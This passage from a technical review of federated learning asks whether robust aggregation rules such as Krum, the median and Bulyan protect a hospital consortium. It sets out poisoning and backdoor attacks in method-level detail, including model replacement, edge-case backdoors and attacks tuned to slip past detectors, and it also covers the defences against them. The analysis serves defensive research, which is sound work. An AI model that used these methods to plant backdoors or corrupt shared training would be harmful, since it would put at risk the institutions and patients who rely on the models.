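| Multi-Krum | 67.6% | 11.2 | 35.3 | 19.7 | 31.7 | 30.4 |
| Bulyan | 66.9% | 11.8 | 34.6 | 30.0 | 40.6 | 41.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 67.7% | 12.9 | 45.0 | 19.4 | 38.7 | 27.9 |
| Median | 65.5% | 12.6 | 39.1 | 19.7 | 34.1 | 39.5 |

Against Bulyan and the median, an attacker who did not know the rule did at least as well as one who knew it. Keeping the rule secret would have helped most with Krum, where the loss was 43.1 points when the attacker knew the rule and 30.2 points otherwise.

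Part of the improvement over Fang and colleagues comes from a better search. Like theirs, it starts with a large $\gamma$ and reduces it, but it then increases $\gamma$ again in ever smaller steps until it is close to the true limit. In the earlier example, this search would find a shift near 1.26$\sigma$ instead of stopping at 0.67$\sigma$.

That cannot explain the trimmed mean, for which the attack of Fang and colleagues is already the best possible in a single round. Even with full knowledge, their attack reduced accuracy by only 15.8 points, compared with 45.8 for the tailored attack. Any hostile values beyond the honest extremes have the same effect on a trimmed mean, so the two attacks should move each parameter by about the same amount per round, but in different directions. Fang and colleagues push against the current direction of training, which changes from round to round. On CIFAR-10,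 Shejwalkar and Houmansadr got the best results against the trimmed mean by subtracting the standard deviation, which lowers every parameter in every round, so the errors add up, as they do in *A Little Is Enough*.

The best direction depends on the task. Reversed signs worked best on MNIST under most rules, and the reversed average worked best on a data set of shopping records. Attackers can find the best direction by simulating a small federation among their own clients, and in the experiments the direction that worked best in the simulation also worked best in the real training. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr report that the models still converged under all their attacks, but to poor solutions.

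### A defence that met its own adaptive attack

Fang and colleagues also proposed a defence. The server keeps a small set of clean records, 100 digits in their test. For each client, it computes the aggregate with and without that client's model and compares the two aggregates' losses on the clean records. It removes the $f$ clients whose inclusion increases the loss most and passes the others to a robust rule. The defence worked fully for the trimmed mean, whose error fell from 23% back to 12%. Krum's error under the attack designed for it fell only from 72% to 58%.

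Shejwalkar and Houmansadr then designed an attack for this check. Every hostile client sends an enormous vector. When the server leaves one of these vectors out, the robust rule used in the check still discards the others, so the aggregate hardly changes. Each hostile client therefore appears as harmless as an honest one, and some pass the check. On MNIST, the attack lowered accuracy by 84.2 percentage points from an original 96.1%.

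The attack works only if the server averages whatever passes the check. Fang and colleagues' design instead combines the remaining models with a robust rule, which would discard enormous vectors. Their check may still have other weaknesses, but this result does not show that the original design fails as completely as the tested version did.

### Consistency without collusion

*PoisonedFL* (2024) bases its attack on consistency from one round to the next. It argues that earlier attacks neglected this and coordinated the hostile clients only within each round. The attack also involves adding fake clients to the system, which would be difficult in a consortium that checks which hospitals may enrol.

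Two years later, *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) dropped the assumption that hostile clients communicate. In its scenario, malicious software infects many clients and acts alone on each one, without a command server that a firewall might notice. The software has no information about the server's aggregation rule or other clients' submissions. This attacker is much weaker than the worst case the proofs cover.

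Each infected client computes its honest submission $\phi$ and sends

$$\phi - \mu\,\frac{\phi}{\lVert \phi \rVert}$$

To choose $\mu$, the attacker records how much the global model changes from round to round. For every parameter, it takes the median of these changes and adds four times their typical deviation from that median. The length of the resulting vector is $\mu$. The attacker assumes that the server's own steps show how large a change it normally accepts.

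Mouri and colleagues define $\phi$ as the client's full set of model weights, and under that definition the attack shrinks the whole model towards zero. All clients start each round from the same global model, so their weights are nearly the same. The infected clients therefore push the model in almost the same direction every round without communicating.

In the experiments, 20% of the clients were hostile. The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points, on MNIST with identically distributed data. SignGuard and FLAME are defences from 2022, and FLTrust is a 2021 defence that compares each update with one the server computes from its own trusted data.

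| Defence | Accuracy without attack | XFED | Min-Max | Fang and colleagues | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 94.6% | 12.2 | 11.4 | 14.3 | 8.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 94.7% | 15.2 | 13.6 | 21.3 | 14.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 94.6% | 12.5 | 9.1 | 11.9 | 4.7 |
| SignGuard | 95.3% | 81.2 | 25.2 | not tested | 6.9 |
| FLAME | 93.3% | 79.2 | 34.1 | not tested | 3.6 |
| FLTrust | 95.5% | 7.4 | 8.3 | not tested | 7.2 |

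Against the older rules, XFED is about as damaging as attacks that need far more information, though the 2019 attack does more harm against the median and the trimmed mean. Against SignGuard and FLAME, XFED leaves the model little better than guessing. PoisonedFL looks weak on these digit images but was among the strongest attacks on CIFAR-10, where it lowered accuracy by 38.2 points under the median and 50.9 under the trimmed mean.

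The results for Fang and colleagues' attack disagree sharply with earlier ones. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr had also tested it on identically distributed MNIST data with a fifth of the clients hostile, and found a loss of less than two points under both the median and the trimmed mean. The networks, training methods and scoring all differed. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr scored the best model from any point in training, while Mouri and colleagues averaged the last tenth of the rounds. Scoring the best model can change the result greatly. When Fang and colleagues picked the model with the lowest test error instead of the last one, the median's error under the partial-knowledge attack fell from 28% to 11%. A server needs reliable test data to pick that model, and the hospitals' server has none.

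Mouri and colleagues consider coordinated attacks unrealistic among institutions such as hospitals, because an attacker would have to break into several well-guarded networks and then keep them in contact. A break-in at a shared software vendor would remove both obstacles, because each infected copy of the software could run XFED by itself.

They recommend FLTrust where the server can collect a small trusted data set, and Multi-Krum where it can't and fewer than 20% of the clients are hostile. With 12 compromised hospitals, the consortium exceeds that share. FLTrust depends on trusted data that resemble the clients' data. On the shopping records, accuracy fell from 73.9% to 61.9% when one class dominated the trusted set. To use FLTrust, the hospitals would have to place a representative sample of patient records on the server, which federated learning is meant to avoid.

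## Why do the guarantees say nothing about backdoors?

The attacks by Fang and colleagues, and those that followed, lower a model's overall accuracy, which the hospitals could notice if they had good test data, whereas a backdoor leaves overall accuracy almost unchanged. A backdoor attacker wants training to converge to a good model, because nobody would deploy a bad one, so a proof of convergence does not protect against backdoors.

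### Rare inputs and averages

The convergence theorems concern the expected error, which is an average over all patients. If the attacker makes the model misdiagnose everyone with a one-in-a-thousand condition, accuracy falls by at most 0.1 percentage points. Ordinary testing would hardly reveal this, because with 10,000 test patients and an accuracy of 90%, chance alone typically moves the measured accuracy by 0.3 points.

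The true gradient is also an average. Suppose the gradient on these patients is ten times as long as $s$, the spread of a gradient computed from a single record. These patients then add only $0.01s$ to the overall gradient. With 552 records per hospital in each round, Krum's convergence theorem allows training to settle where the overall gradient is about as long as $s$, which is a hundred times what these patients add.

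Some backdoors respond to a pattern that never occurs naturally, such as a bright square in the corner of an image. Images with such a pattern have probability zero, so they do not affect the expected error. Even a theorem that guaranteed the lowest possible expected error would not constrain the model's behaviour on them.

Strongly convex error functions are a partial exception, because Yin and colleagues bound the distance between the trained model and the single best one. A linear model scores an input $z$ by the inner product $\langle w, z\rangle$, so if its parameters are within a distance $r$ of the best ones, each score differs from the best model's by at most $r\lVert z\rVert$. A small enough $r$ would rule out backdoors for every input, however rare. But the proven bounds are far too loose for this in models with many parameters, and the error functions of neural networks aren't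 convex. Many settings of a network's parameters give nearly the same average error, and some contain a backdoor.

### Model replacement under plain averaging

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, showed how a single client can plant a backdoor in a single round. Let $G$ be the current global model, $L_i$ the model that client $i$ sends back, and $c$ the factor by which the server multiplies the summed changes. For a plain average of 51 hospitals, $c$ is 1/51. The next global model is

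$$G' = G + c\sum_i (L_i - G)$$

The attacker has trained a backdoored model $X$ and wants $G'$ to equal it. Solving for the attacker's own submission $L_a$ gives

$$L_a = G + \frac{1}{c}(X - G) - \sum_{i \neq a}(L_i - G)$$

This is the same calculation that lets one client take over an average, and the last term requires knowledge of everyone else's updates. The attacker can simply leave that term out. The result is then

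$$G' = X + c\sum_{i \neq a}(L_i - G)$$

which is the backdoored model plus one round of honest training. Late in training the honest changes largely cancel out, so $X$ survives almost intact. One compromised hospital would multiply its change by 51. If all 12 shared the work, each would multiply by only 4.25.

A change multiplied by 51 is easy to spot. The attacker therefore trains $X$ to minimise

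$$\alpha\,\ell_{\text{class}} + (1-\alpha)\,\ell_{\text{anomaly}}$$

The first term of the attacker's objective is the error on a mixture of ordinary and backdoor examples. The second penalises whatever the server's detector checks for, such as a large distance from the current global model. The backdoor version of *A Little Is Enough* uses the same kind of objective. If the server checks only the length of an update, the attacker can train without the penalty and then scale the update to exactly the maximum permitted length.

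Most of the backdoors in this paper respond to unaltered inputs. In one test on CIFAR-10, with 100 clients of whom ten took part in each round, the attacker wanted the model to label green cars as birds. Other versions used cars with racing stripes and cars in front of a striped wall. One submission in one round raised the backdoor's success to nearly 100% without reducing accuracy on the main task. However, Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured success on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of only three photographs, so it is unclear how well the backdoor generalises to other green cars.

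They also trained a word predictor on posts by about 83,000 Reddit users. The attacker wanted it to complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious", and similar sentences with other chosen words. An attacker who controlled 0.01% of the users, about eight people, reached a mean success rate of 50%. An attacker who could only alter training data needed many more accounts, but the paper gives inconsistent numbers, 400 in the introduction and 2.5% of users (about 2,000) in the results section.

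Backdoors planted near convergence lasted much longer than those planted early in training, which honest updates soon overwrote. A single submission could also carry ten backdoor sentences, each with a success rate of at least 90%, while accuracy on the main task fell by less than 1%.

### Targeted attacks on Krum and the median

Those results are all for plain averaging. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found the attack easier against Krum, because Krum adopts one submission whole and the attacker doesn't need to scale it up. The attacker submits a backdoored model close to the current global model. In a test with 1,000 clients in one round, Krum was very likely to pick this model even when the attacker controlled a tiny fraction of the clients. The geometric reason is the same as for the shifted update. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that a similar attack would work against Multi-Krum, but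 they don't report testing it.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues acknowledge that the coordinate-wise median protected against model replacement, but they object that it reduced accuracy. Without any attack, the word predictor reached 16.2% accuracy under the median and 19.3% under averaging. They conclude that Byzantine-tolerant rules ensure convergence "but not integrity".

*Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2018) tested an attack with a smaller goal against both rules. One of ten clients was hostile and tried to make the model label a single picture of a sandal as a sneaker. The clients trained on identically distributed data from Fashion-MNIST. A wrong answer on one image in a test set of 10,000 lowers accuracy by 0.01 percentage points.

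Under averaging, the attacker multiplied its change by ten, and after three rounds the model classified the sandal as a sneaker with high confidence. Against Krum, the attacker alternated between training on the target image and training to make its update look honest. Krum selected that update in 26 of 40 rounds, and the attack succeeded. The paper is inconsistent about whether the model under Krum stayed accurate on other images. Under the median, the model gave the wrong label with nearly 90% confidence in 11 of 14 rounds and stayed accurate on other images, even though the attacker didn't scale up its change. One hostile client in ten is well within the number that Krum and the median are supposed to tolerate.

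A single client can move the median only slightly at each parameter, so its success there needs an explanation. Let $a_j$ be the rate at which the score for the attacker's label on the chosen image changes with parameter $j$. If the attacker moves every parameter by a small amount $\delta$ in whichever direction helps, the score changes by about

$$\delta\sum_{j=1}^{d} |a_j|$$

A shift of the same size with random signs changes the score by only about $\delta\sqrt{\sum_j a_j^2}$. When the $a_j$ are similar in size, a shift whose signs match theirs changes the score $\sqrt d$ times as much, or 1,000 times as much for a model with a million parameters. Limiting the change at each parameter therefore does little to limit the change in the model's answer to one particular input.

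Bhagoji and colleagues say the two rules failed because the proofs cover an attacker who wants to make the model useless, while their own attacker wants a model that works well apart from one error.

### Do clipping and noise suffice?

Another defence, norm clipping, keeps the average but limits each client's contribution by shortening every update longer than some bound $M$. The server may also add random noise to the result. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried this with 1,000 clients per round. For some sentences, the backdoor still worked well when 5% of the clients were hostile. Settings strict enough to stop it also made the word predictor much worse.

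Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*. They used handwritten digits from 3,383 people, 30 of whom took part in each round, and an attacker who wanted the model to read certain people's 7s as 1s. The attacker knew the clipping bound and kept its update within it. With one hostile client in every round, clipping updates to a length of 3 stopped the backdoor and hardly affected the main task. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2. Clipping at 5 was not enough alone, but adding a little noise helped. The attack also became weaker when fewer than 1% of all users were hostile.

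These settings would not carry over to the hospitals. After clipping, $f$ hostile clients among $n$ can move the average by at most $fM/n$ in one round. In the handwriting experiment, this limit was 0.1 for the bound that worked and 0.17 for the bound that was too loose. With 12 hostile hospitals out of 51 and the same bound of 3, it would be 0.71. The comparison is rough because the models and data differ, but a consortium that expects so many attackers would need a much tighter bound, which would also shorten honest updates.

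The defence works better on some tasks than others. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) found that clipping reduced a backdoor's success rate from 90% to 26% on CIFAR-10 without affecting the main task. On Reddit comments, the success rate was still 60% to 70% with clipping, and noise lowered it only slightly more.

Sun and colleagues also let honest clients hold correctly labelled examples of the attacked inputs, so their training worked against the backdoor in every round. They thought better attacks within the clipping bound might exist.

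### Edge-case backdoors

*Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) uses inputs that honest clients are unlikely to have. The paper defines a $p$-edge-case set as a set of examples in which every input has probability at most $p$, for some small $p > 0$. The inputs are rare but natural, and a good model would normally handle them correctly.

The attack on CIFAR-10 used photographs of Southwest Airlines planes, which do not appear in that data set, labelled as trucks. The attack on handwriting recognition used 7s from old Swedish church records, labelled as 1s. The attack on a model that judges whether tweets are positive or negative used positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos, labelled as negative.

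In the weakest version of the attack, the hostile client trains normally on a mixture of ordinary and edge-case data. In a stronger version, the client controls its update directly and keeps pulling its model back to within a fixed distance of the global model during training, so that the update does not stand out. It can also combine this with model replacement. The table shows the outcomes on photographs and tweets when ten clients took part in each round and the attacker joined every tenth round. In the table, "geometric median" refers to RFA, a rule that approximates it.

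| Defence | Attacker only alters its data | Attacker controls its update |
|---|---|---|
| Norm clipping | succeeded | succeeded |
| Geometric median | succeeded | succeeded |
| Krum | failed | succeeded |
| Multi-Krum | failed on photographs, succeeded on tweets | succeeded |

Krum and Multi-Krum stopped most of the attacks that used only altered data, because training on unusual images produces an unusually large update, a weakness Wang and colleagues acknowledge. To get past these rules, the stronger attackers had to choose a smaller distance than the one that passed norm clipping, so they needed to know something about the defence. When Krum accepted a hostile update, the rule made the attack more effective.

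When honest clients held half of the edge-case examples with correct labels, the attack weakened but was still fairly strong. This explains much of the disagreement with Sun and colleagues. For the hospitals, it means the easiest patients to target are those with a condition that few members ever see.

The defences also disadvantage honest hospitals that see such patients. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues gave ten honest clients correctly labelled photographs of Southwest planes, and Krum never selected any of their updates. In another, an honest client had 588 extra photographs of planes from the airline WOW. Krum kept rejecting its updates, and the final model did poorly on those planes. A hospital that treats an unusual condition could therefore have its updates discarded, although its data would be the best protection against a backdoor for that condition.

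Noise had a similar drawback. Enough of it blocked the backdoor but reduced accuracy, more so on Southwest planes than on the ordinary test images. Smaller networks were harder to backdoor than large ones but less accurate.

### Are backdoors unavoidable and undetectable?

Wang and colleagues also make two theoretical claims. The first is that a defence against backdoors would also have to solve the problem of adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a model err. Researchers have worked on this for years without finding a general solution.

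Their theorem concerns one layer of a fully connected network, with weight matrix $W$. Let $a(x)$ be the vector of numbers that this layer receives when the network's input is $x$. The attacker looks for a new matrix $W' = W + D$ such that

$$D\,a(x) = 0 \ \text{ for every ordinary input } x$$

$$D\,a(z) = W\big(a(z+e_z) - a(z)\big) \ \text{ for every backdoor input } z$$

Here $e_z$ is a small change, of length at most $\epsilon$, that would turn $z$ into an adversarial example. The first condition leaves the network's answers on ordinary inputs as they were. The second makes the network treat the unaltered $z$ as if it were the adversarial example. If the vectors $a(x)$ and $a(z)$ are all linearly independent, a solution exists with

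$$\lVert D\rVert \leq \frac{\epsilon\sqrt{k}}{\rho}$$

where $k$ is the number of backdoor inputs and $\rho$ is the smallest singular value of the matrix made up of all these vectors. The bound also assumes that no weight matrix has a norm above 1.

The theorem's assumption of linear independence is very restrictive, because it can hold only when a layer is at least as wide as the number of inputs it handles. The last layer of the paper's CIFAR-10 network receives 512 numbers, so at most 512 of its input vectors can be linearly independent. The training set has 50,000 images, and the attacker alone uses 784.

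Where the assumption does hold, the attacker can create a backdoor without adversarial examples by replacing the second condition with $W'a(z) = W a(x)$, where $x$ is any input that already receives the desired label. This is solvable for the same reason, and the rest of the network gives $z$ the same label as $x$. Adversarial examples only help to keep the change in the weights small. The theorem therefore supports a narrower claim than the paper's abstract makes. It shows that in very wide networks, backdoored weights always exist, and that they may lie close to the original ones if the model has adversarial examples. It does not show that an attacker can steer training to those weights through a particular aggregation rule.

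The second claim is that backdoors are hard to detect. Wang and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network agrees with a given labelling function on every possible input. They translate a logical formula into a network that outputs a nonzero value for some input exactly when the formula can be satisfied. A fast method for checking whether this network always outputs zero would therefore also decide whether the formula can be satisfied, a problem with no known fast method.

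The proof is sound, but it counts any disagreement with the correct labels as a backdoor, so every model that makes mistakes has one. NP-hardness is also a worst-case result. It rules out a fast test that works for every network, unless P equals NP, but a test that catches most backdoors in practice could still exist.

According to a further proposition in *Attack of the Tails* (2020), a backdoor can hide in a region so improbable that a gradient-based search will almost certainly miss it. The printed proof contains an error. It uses inputs made up of $n$ independent random numbers between 0 and 1, and places the backdoor where their average is at least 1/2. The paper bounds the probability of this region by $e^{-n/2}$, but by symmetry it is exactly one half. The NeurIPS meta-review nevertheless called the paper "technically sound".

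Changing the threshold to 3/4 repairs the error, because Hoeffding's inequality then bounds the probability by $e^{-n/8}$, which is less than four in a million for $n = 100$. The repaired result still covers only a contrived pair of functions that are zero almost everywhere, so gradients cannot guide a search. Anyone who can read the weights would see the threshold immediately.

### Backdoors under robust rules since 2025

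Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, tested defences against an attacker who sees every honest update and knows the aggregation rule, as the Byzantine proofs assume. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients. Against Krum, the attacker starts with a backdoored update and moves it towards the honest mean until Krum selects it. The median of means puts clients into random groups, averages each group's updates and takes the median of the averages. Against this defence, the attacker sends enormous updates that shift many parameters a little.

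The experiments also tested a second step, in which the server retrains each aggregated model on 2,000 of its own clean images. In the table, Multi-Metrics is a 2023 defence that scores updates by several kinds of distance. Success is the share of backdoor inputs that receive the attacker's label. It was measured with the number of hostile clients shown, or with eight where the defence withstood the attack.

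| Defence | Hostile clients needed, of 20 | Success | Needed after retraining | Success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 1 | 97% | more than 8 | 27% |
| Norm clipping | 1 | 90% | 4 | 68% |
| Median of means | 2 | 99.8% | 2 | 85% |
| FLAME | 2 | 56% | more than 8 | 14% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | 99% | more than 8 | 36% |

Krum is meant to tolerate up to eight hostile clients out of 20, but one was enough to defeat it. Retraining alone also failed against one hostile client. Combining Krum with retraining worked much better. Fenaux and colleagues base their theory on the reason for this, which is that robust rules force the attacker to keep its changes small, and retraining removes backdoors that depend on small changes.

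Fenaux and colleagues describe three of the combinations as undefeated, but they count a defence as broken only when the attack's success rate reaches 50%. With Multi-Metrics and retraining, more than a third of the backdoor inputs still received the attacker's label. The attacks were also designed for the first step alone. They argue that the best attack on that step is also the best on the combination, but their argument is based only on how far an update deviates from the honest ones. An attacker might find an update direction that retraining removes less easily. The hospitals would also need clean patient records on the server, as they would for FLTrust.

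*Beyond Corner Patches* (Herath, Zhao and Bagchi, 2026) tests triggers that could occur in real life. In one task, the model had to recognise hair colour, and the attackers wanted it to answer "black" for anyone wearing sunglasses. In the other, they wanted it to mistake a stop sign with a small blue cap above it for a different sign. Two of eight clients were hostile, which is within Multi-Krum's usual limit. The table gives the percentage of images with the trigger that received the attackers' label. In the simple attack, hostile clients just train on mislabelled images, while in the new attack, SABLE, they also keep their updates close to the global model to look honest.

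| Rule | Hair colour, simple attack | Hair colour, SABLE | Traffic signs, simple attack | Traffic signs, SABLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 77.2 | 81.3 | 96.6 | 100.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 80.0 | 86.5 | 97.8 | 99.4 |
| Multi-Krum | 52.1 | 84.5 | 63.4 | 98.4 |
| FLAME | 59.3 | 59.8 | 98.8 | 99.4 |
| FilterFL | 62.1 | 87.8 | 89.8 | 90.0 |

FilterFL is a recent defence designed specifically against backdoors. Multi-Krum partly suppressed the simple attack but not SABLE, so a hospital that tested only the simple attack would again greatly overestimate its protection. Under Multi-Krum, SABLE noticeably reduced accuracy on ordinary hair-colour images, to 79.5% from 87.5% when only the six honest clients took part.

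### Certificates for individual predictions

Some proofs do address backdoors. *CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) certifies individual predictions instead of convergence. In each round, the server averages the updates and shortens the whole model's parameter vector to a fixed maximum length. In every round but the last, it then adds random noise to every parameter. To classify an input, CRFL makes many noisy copies of the final model and takes a majority vote of their predictions.

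The proof shows that if a backdoor changes the training data only a little, the resulting model is close to the one trained without it, and adding noise makes their votes nearly the same. A clear enough majority must then stay the same. For each input, CRFL either declines to answer or returns a label with a radius, and it certifies that a backdoor with a magnitude below that radius would not have changed the label.

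The magnitude measures how far the attackers alter their training records, including the labels. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, turning a 5 × 5 square of an image from black to white is a change of length 5, not counting the new label. The certified size differs from input to input and also depends on the number of attackers and the share of records they poison.

The vote has to be clear because the server estimates it from a limited number of copies. With 1,000 copies and an error tolerance of 0.1% in the paper's confidence formula, the server issues a certificate only if the leading label is at least about 12 percentage points ahead of the next one. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) found that more noise extends the certified radius but noticeably lowers accuracy.

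CRFL's attackers are much more limited than Byzantine clients. They train by the normal procedure on altered records, multiply the resulting update by a fixed factor, and attack only once, with all of them attacking in the same round. The certificate does not cover twelve hospitals that stay compromised for months and send any vectors they like.

Xie, Chen and colleagues mention a different method by Cao and colleagues, which certifies predictions against up to a certain number of hostile clients. It trains hundreds of models, each on a random subset of the clients, and combines their predictions by vote. Hostile clients can influence only the models they help train. The guarantee covers every kind of backdoor if more than half of the possible subsets contain no hostile client.

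That condition would limit each of the consortium's models to learning from at most two hospitals. With 12 of 51 hospitals compromised, 58% of all pairs include no compromised hospital, but only 44% of all groups of three are clean. In the worst case, about 86% of the models trained on clean pairs would also have to agree on a diagnosis before the hospitals could certify it.

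## Did the attacks really stay inside the stated assumptions?

None of the attacks described so far refutes a theorem, even though the models failed while the number of hostile clients stayed within the limits. Each theorem states only that a conclusion follows if certain conditions hold. A counterexample would need both honest updates that meet every condition and an outcome that the conclusion rules out.

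The table covers the main pairs of attack and rule. The figures in parentheses show each rule's limit on the number of hostile clients.

| Attack | Rule | Hostile clients | Did the honest updates meet the conditions? | Did the outcome contradict the conclusion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large change, El Mhamdi and colleagues | Krum | 27 of 57 (27) | No measurement, but the spread had to stay below 0.5% | No, training converged to a useless model |
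| Small shift, Baruch and colleagues | Krum | 12 of 51 (24) | Almost certainly not | Unknown |
| | Bulyan | 12 of 51 (12) | Almost certainly not | Unknown |
| | Trimmed mean | 12 of 51 (25) | The proof covers another version of the rule | No |
| Reversed mean, Xie and colleagues | Krum | 11 of 25 (11) | No | Yes, but only because the condition failed |
| | Median | 12 of 25 (12) | No, the model had too many parameters | No, the bound allows reversed steps |
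| Optimised attack, Fang and colleagues | Krum | 20 of 100 (48) | Not in the main tests, where clients' data differed | Unknown |
| | Trimmed mean | 20 of 100 (49) | Not in the main tests | No, the proven rates still hold |
| | Median | 20 of 100 (49) | No | No, the proven rates still hold |
| Min-Max and Min-Sum, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr | Krum | 10 of 50 (23) | Same distribution, but no measurement of the spread | No, training converged to a poor model |
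| | Bulyan | 10 of 50 (11) | Same distribution, but no measurement of the spread | No, training converged to a poor model |
| Backdoor for one image, Bhagoji and colleagues | Krum | 1 of 10 (3) | No measurement | No, the proof does not cover chosen inputs |
| | Median | 1 of 10 (4) | No measurement | No, the proof does not cover chosen inputs |

The attackers stayed within their limits in every row. Several also needed less knowledge than Krum's proof allows, since the small shift, Min-Max and Min-Sum attacks can all work without access to the honest updates.

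The honest clients often did not meet the conditions that the proofs set for them. Some mismatches are visible in the experimental design, such as the uneven data in Fang and colleagues' main tests. In Baruch and colleagues' experiments, clients trained locally and returned their final parameters, whereas Krum's proof is about gradients. The two are equivalent if a client takes one training step per round. After several steps, its update is no longer the unbiased estimate of the gradient that the proof requires.

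Several entries in the last column are "unknown" because the attack papers report accuracy, error rates or training loss, but Krum's single-round theorem is about the direction and size of the rule's output, which hardly anyone measured. The reversed mean is an exception, because a server that adopts it certainly moves in the wrong direction on average.

One attack paper does describe a theorem as refuted. In it, Baruch and colleagues write that the Bulyan paper "already negate[s] the proof" that Krum is $(\alpha, f)$-Byzantine resilient. This is a misreading, because that property limits only the output of a single round, so Krum can satisfy it and still produce a useless model after a thousand rounds.

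### How often did training meet the variance condition?

Krum's variance condition is the easiest to test, because it only requires comparing the spread of the honest updates with the length of the gradient at each training step. El-Mhamdi and colleagues made this comparison in 2020 across 400 training runs under attack. They trained a digit classifier with 51 clients, 12 or 24 of them hostile, and a CIFAR-10 classifier with 25 clients, 5 or 11 of them hostile. The attackers used either the small shift or the reversed mean, and the server used Multi-Krum, the median or Bulyan. The researchers also varied the learning rate and where the system computed momentum, and repeated every combination five times.

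Krum's condition did not hold at any step in 394 of the 400 runs. The other six runs all trained the CIFAR-10 model, and neither Krum's condition nor the median's held for more than four of the 3,000 steps in any of them. The honest variance was often at least ten times too large for all three rules, and in most experiments it was often ten to a hundred times too large.

In 240 of the runs, fewer than a quarter of the clients were hostile, and at least 234 of those runs never met Krum's condition. The condition is especially strict when nearly half of the clients are hostile, but that cannot explain failures in these runs. Honest clients also sent momentum in half of all the runs, which is meant to reduce the spread relative to the gradient.

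Variance is inversely proportional to batch size, so removing an excess of ten to a hundred times would require batches ten to a hundred times larger. In these runs, each client computed its gradient from 83 digits or 50 photographs, so it would have needed 830 to 8,300 digits or 500 to 5,000 photographs per step. If 51 clients shared the 60,000 training digits equally, each would have fewer than 1,200 in total.

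These measurements come from new runs rather than the original attacks, but El-Mhamdi and colleagues copied the digit classifier and its data from Baruch and colleagues, and the CIFAR-10 model from Xie and colleagues. The best accuracy under Krum was also close to what Baruch and colleagues had found, at about 80% on the digits and 20% on CIFAR-10. El-Mhamdi and colleagues concluded that the original experiments had probably failed to meet the condition too, and they report that Baruch and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a different experiment.

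El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Guirguis had earlier tested whether larger batches would be enough. In *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019), they measured the spread relative to the gradient's length during the first 100 training steps, for batches of up to 256 images. Multi-Krum's condition failed at every batch size. Minimum-diameter averaging, the most tolerant rule in the earlier comparison, met its condition with one hostile client at batches of 32 and 128, but with five hostile clients it did not meet it even at 256.

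For 18 clients, five of them hostile, the paper gives Krum's limit on the spread as 8% of the gradient's length, which agrees with the formula for $\eta$ (1/12.0, or 8.3%). The limit for minimum-diameter averaging is 92%, based on the constants listed by Guerraoui and colleagues. If the spread was above 92% with 256 images, Krum would have needed batches more than 120 times as large, or over 30,000 images per client at each step. The first 100 steps are a favourable time to measure, because the gradient usually shrinks later.

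In the same paper, when the condition failed and eight of 20 clients were hostile, the small shift reduced the accuracy of a model trained with minimum-diameter averaging from 67% to about 40%. The researchers blame the unmet condition, explaining that robust rules work much like a vote, so if the honest majority's updates look random, a coordinated minority decides the outcome.

In all of these measurements, the honest clients drew their data from one distribution. *SpectralKrum* points out that differences between clients' data violate the tight clustering that Krum's guarantee assumes, so 51 real hospitals should expect a larger spread. They could measure it with *Garfield* (2020), a system for building Byzantine-resilient training that includes a small tool for this. The tool checks at every step whether each rule's condition holds and reports how often it does. The hospitals would have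 to run it in a trial with members they trust, because hostile clients could send updates near the mean and make the spread look smaller.

*Garfield* recommends Bulyan for models that have millions of parameters and face a strong attacker. But with Bulyan, the hospitals would still have to meet the same variance condition as with Krum.

### What could a small shift do if the condition held?

Suppose the hospitals did meet Krum's condition. The spread of an honest update, $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$, would then be less than 1/23.5 of the gradient's length. On the digits, the 12 attackers of Baruch and colleagues shifted every parameter by $z = 1.5$ standard deviations, which makes a vector of length $1.5\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$. If Krum selected the shifted update, its expected distance from the true gradient, as a share of the gradient's length, would be

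$$\frac{1.5\,\sqrt{d}\,\sigma}{\lVert g \rVert} \;<\; \frac{1.5}{23.5} \;\approx\; 6\%$$

If a vector is off by 6%, it still points within four degrees of the true gradient, so a small step in that direction lowers the model's error almost as fast as an honest step would. Noise already throws an ordinary honest update off by up to about 4%, so the attackers would do little more harm than noise does.

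The median's error is also about 6%. Twelve attackers can move the median by about 0.39 standard deviations per parameter, and its own condition limits the spread to 16% of the gradient's length.

Repeating the shift in every round would not change this conclusion while the condition holds. The shift can cancel the gradient only where the gradient's length is at most $1.5\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$. The spread is then at least 67% of that length, and the condition allows only 4.3%.

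But in the measured runs, the variance was often ten to a hundred times too large, which makes the spread about three to ten times too large. The same shift then amounts to 20% to 64% of the gradient's length, with the same sign in every round. The attack is therefore damaging when honest updates are noisy, as they were in nearly every step El-Mhamdi and colleagues measured.

Even where the condition holds, this reassurance applies only to a small shift in every parameter, not to every update Krum might select. By the earlier geometry, attackers could instead change a single parameter by $1.36\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$, which is up to 5.8% of the gradient's length. In a model with a million parameters, a typical coordinate of the gradient is a thousandth of its length, so the attackers could move that parameter up to about 58 times as far as a typical honest step would. The average error would still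 fall after a small enough step, but the model might drift into a region that honest training would never reach.

### Did the attackers misapply the theorems, or were the guarantees empty?

Defenders of the aggregation rules can reply that the attacks violated the theorems' assumptions. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Baruch and colleagues, playing devil's advocate, summed up its message as defences failing "outside their working hypothesis" and asked whether this was a tautology. The reviewer wanted a proper analysis of what was wrong with the hypothesis, especially whether the honest clients' variance was too high.

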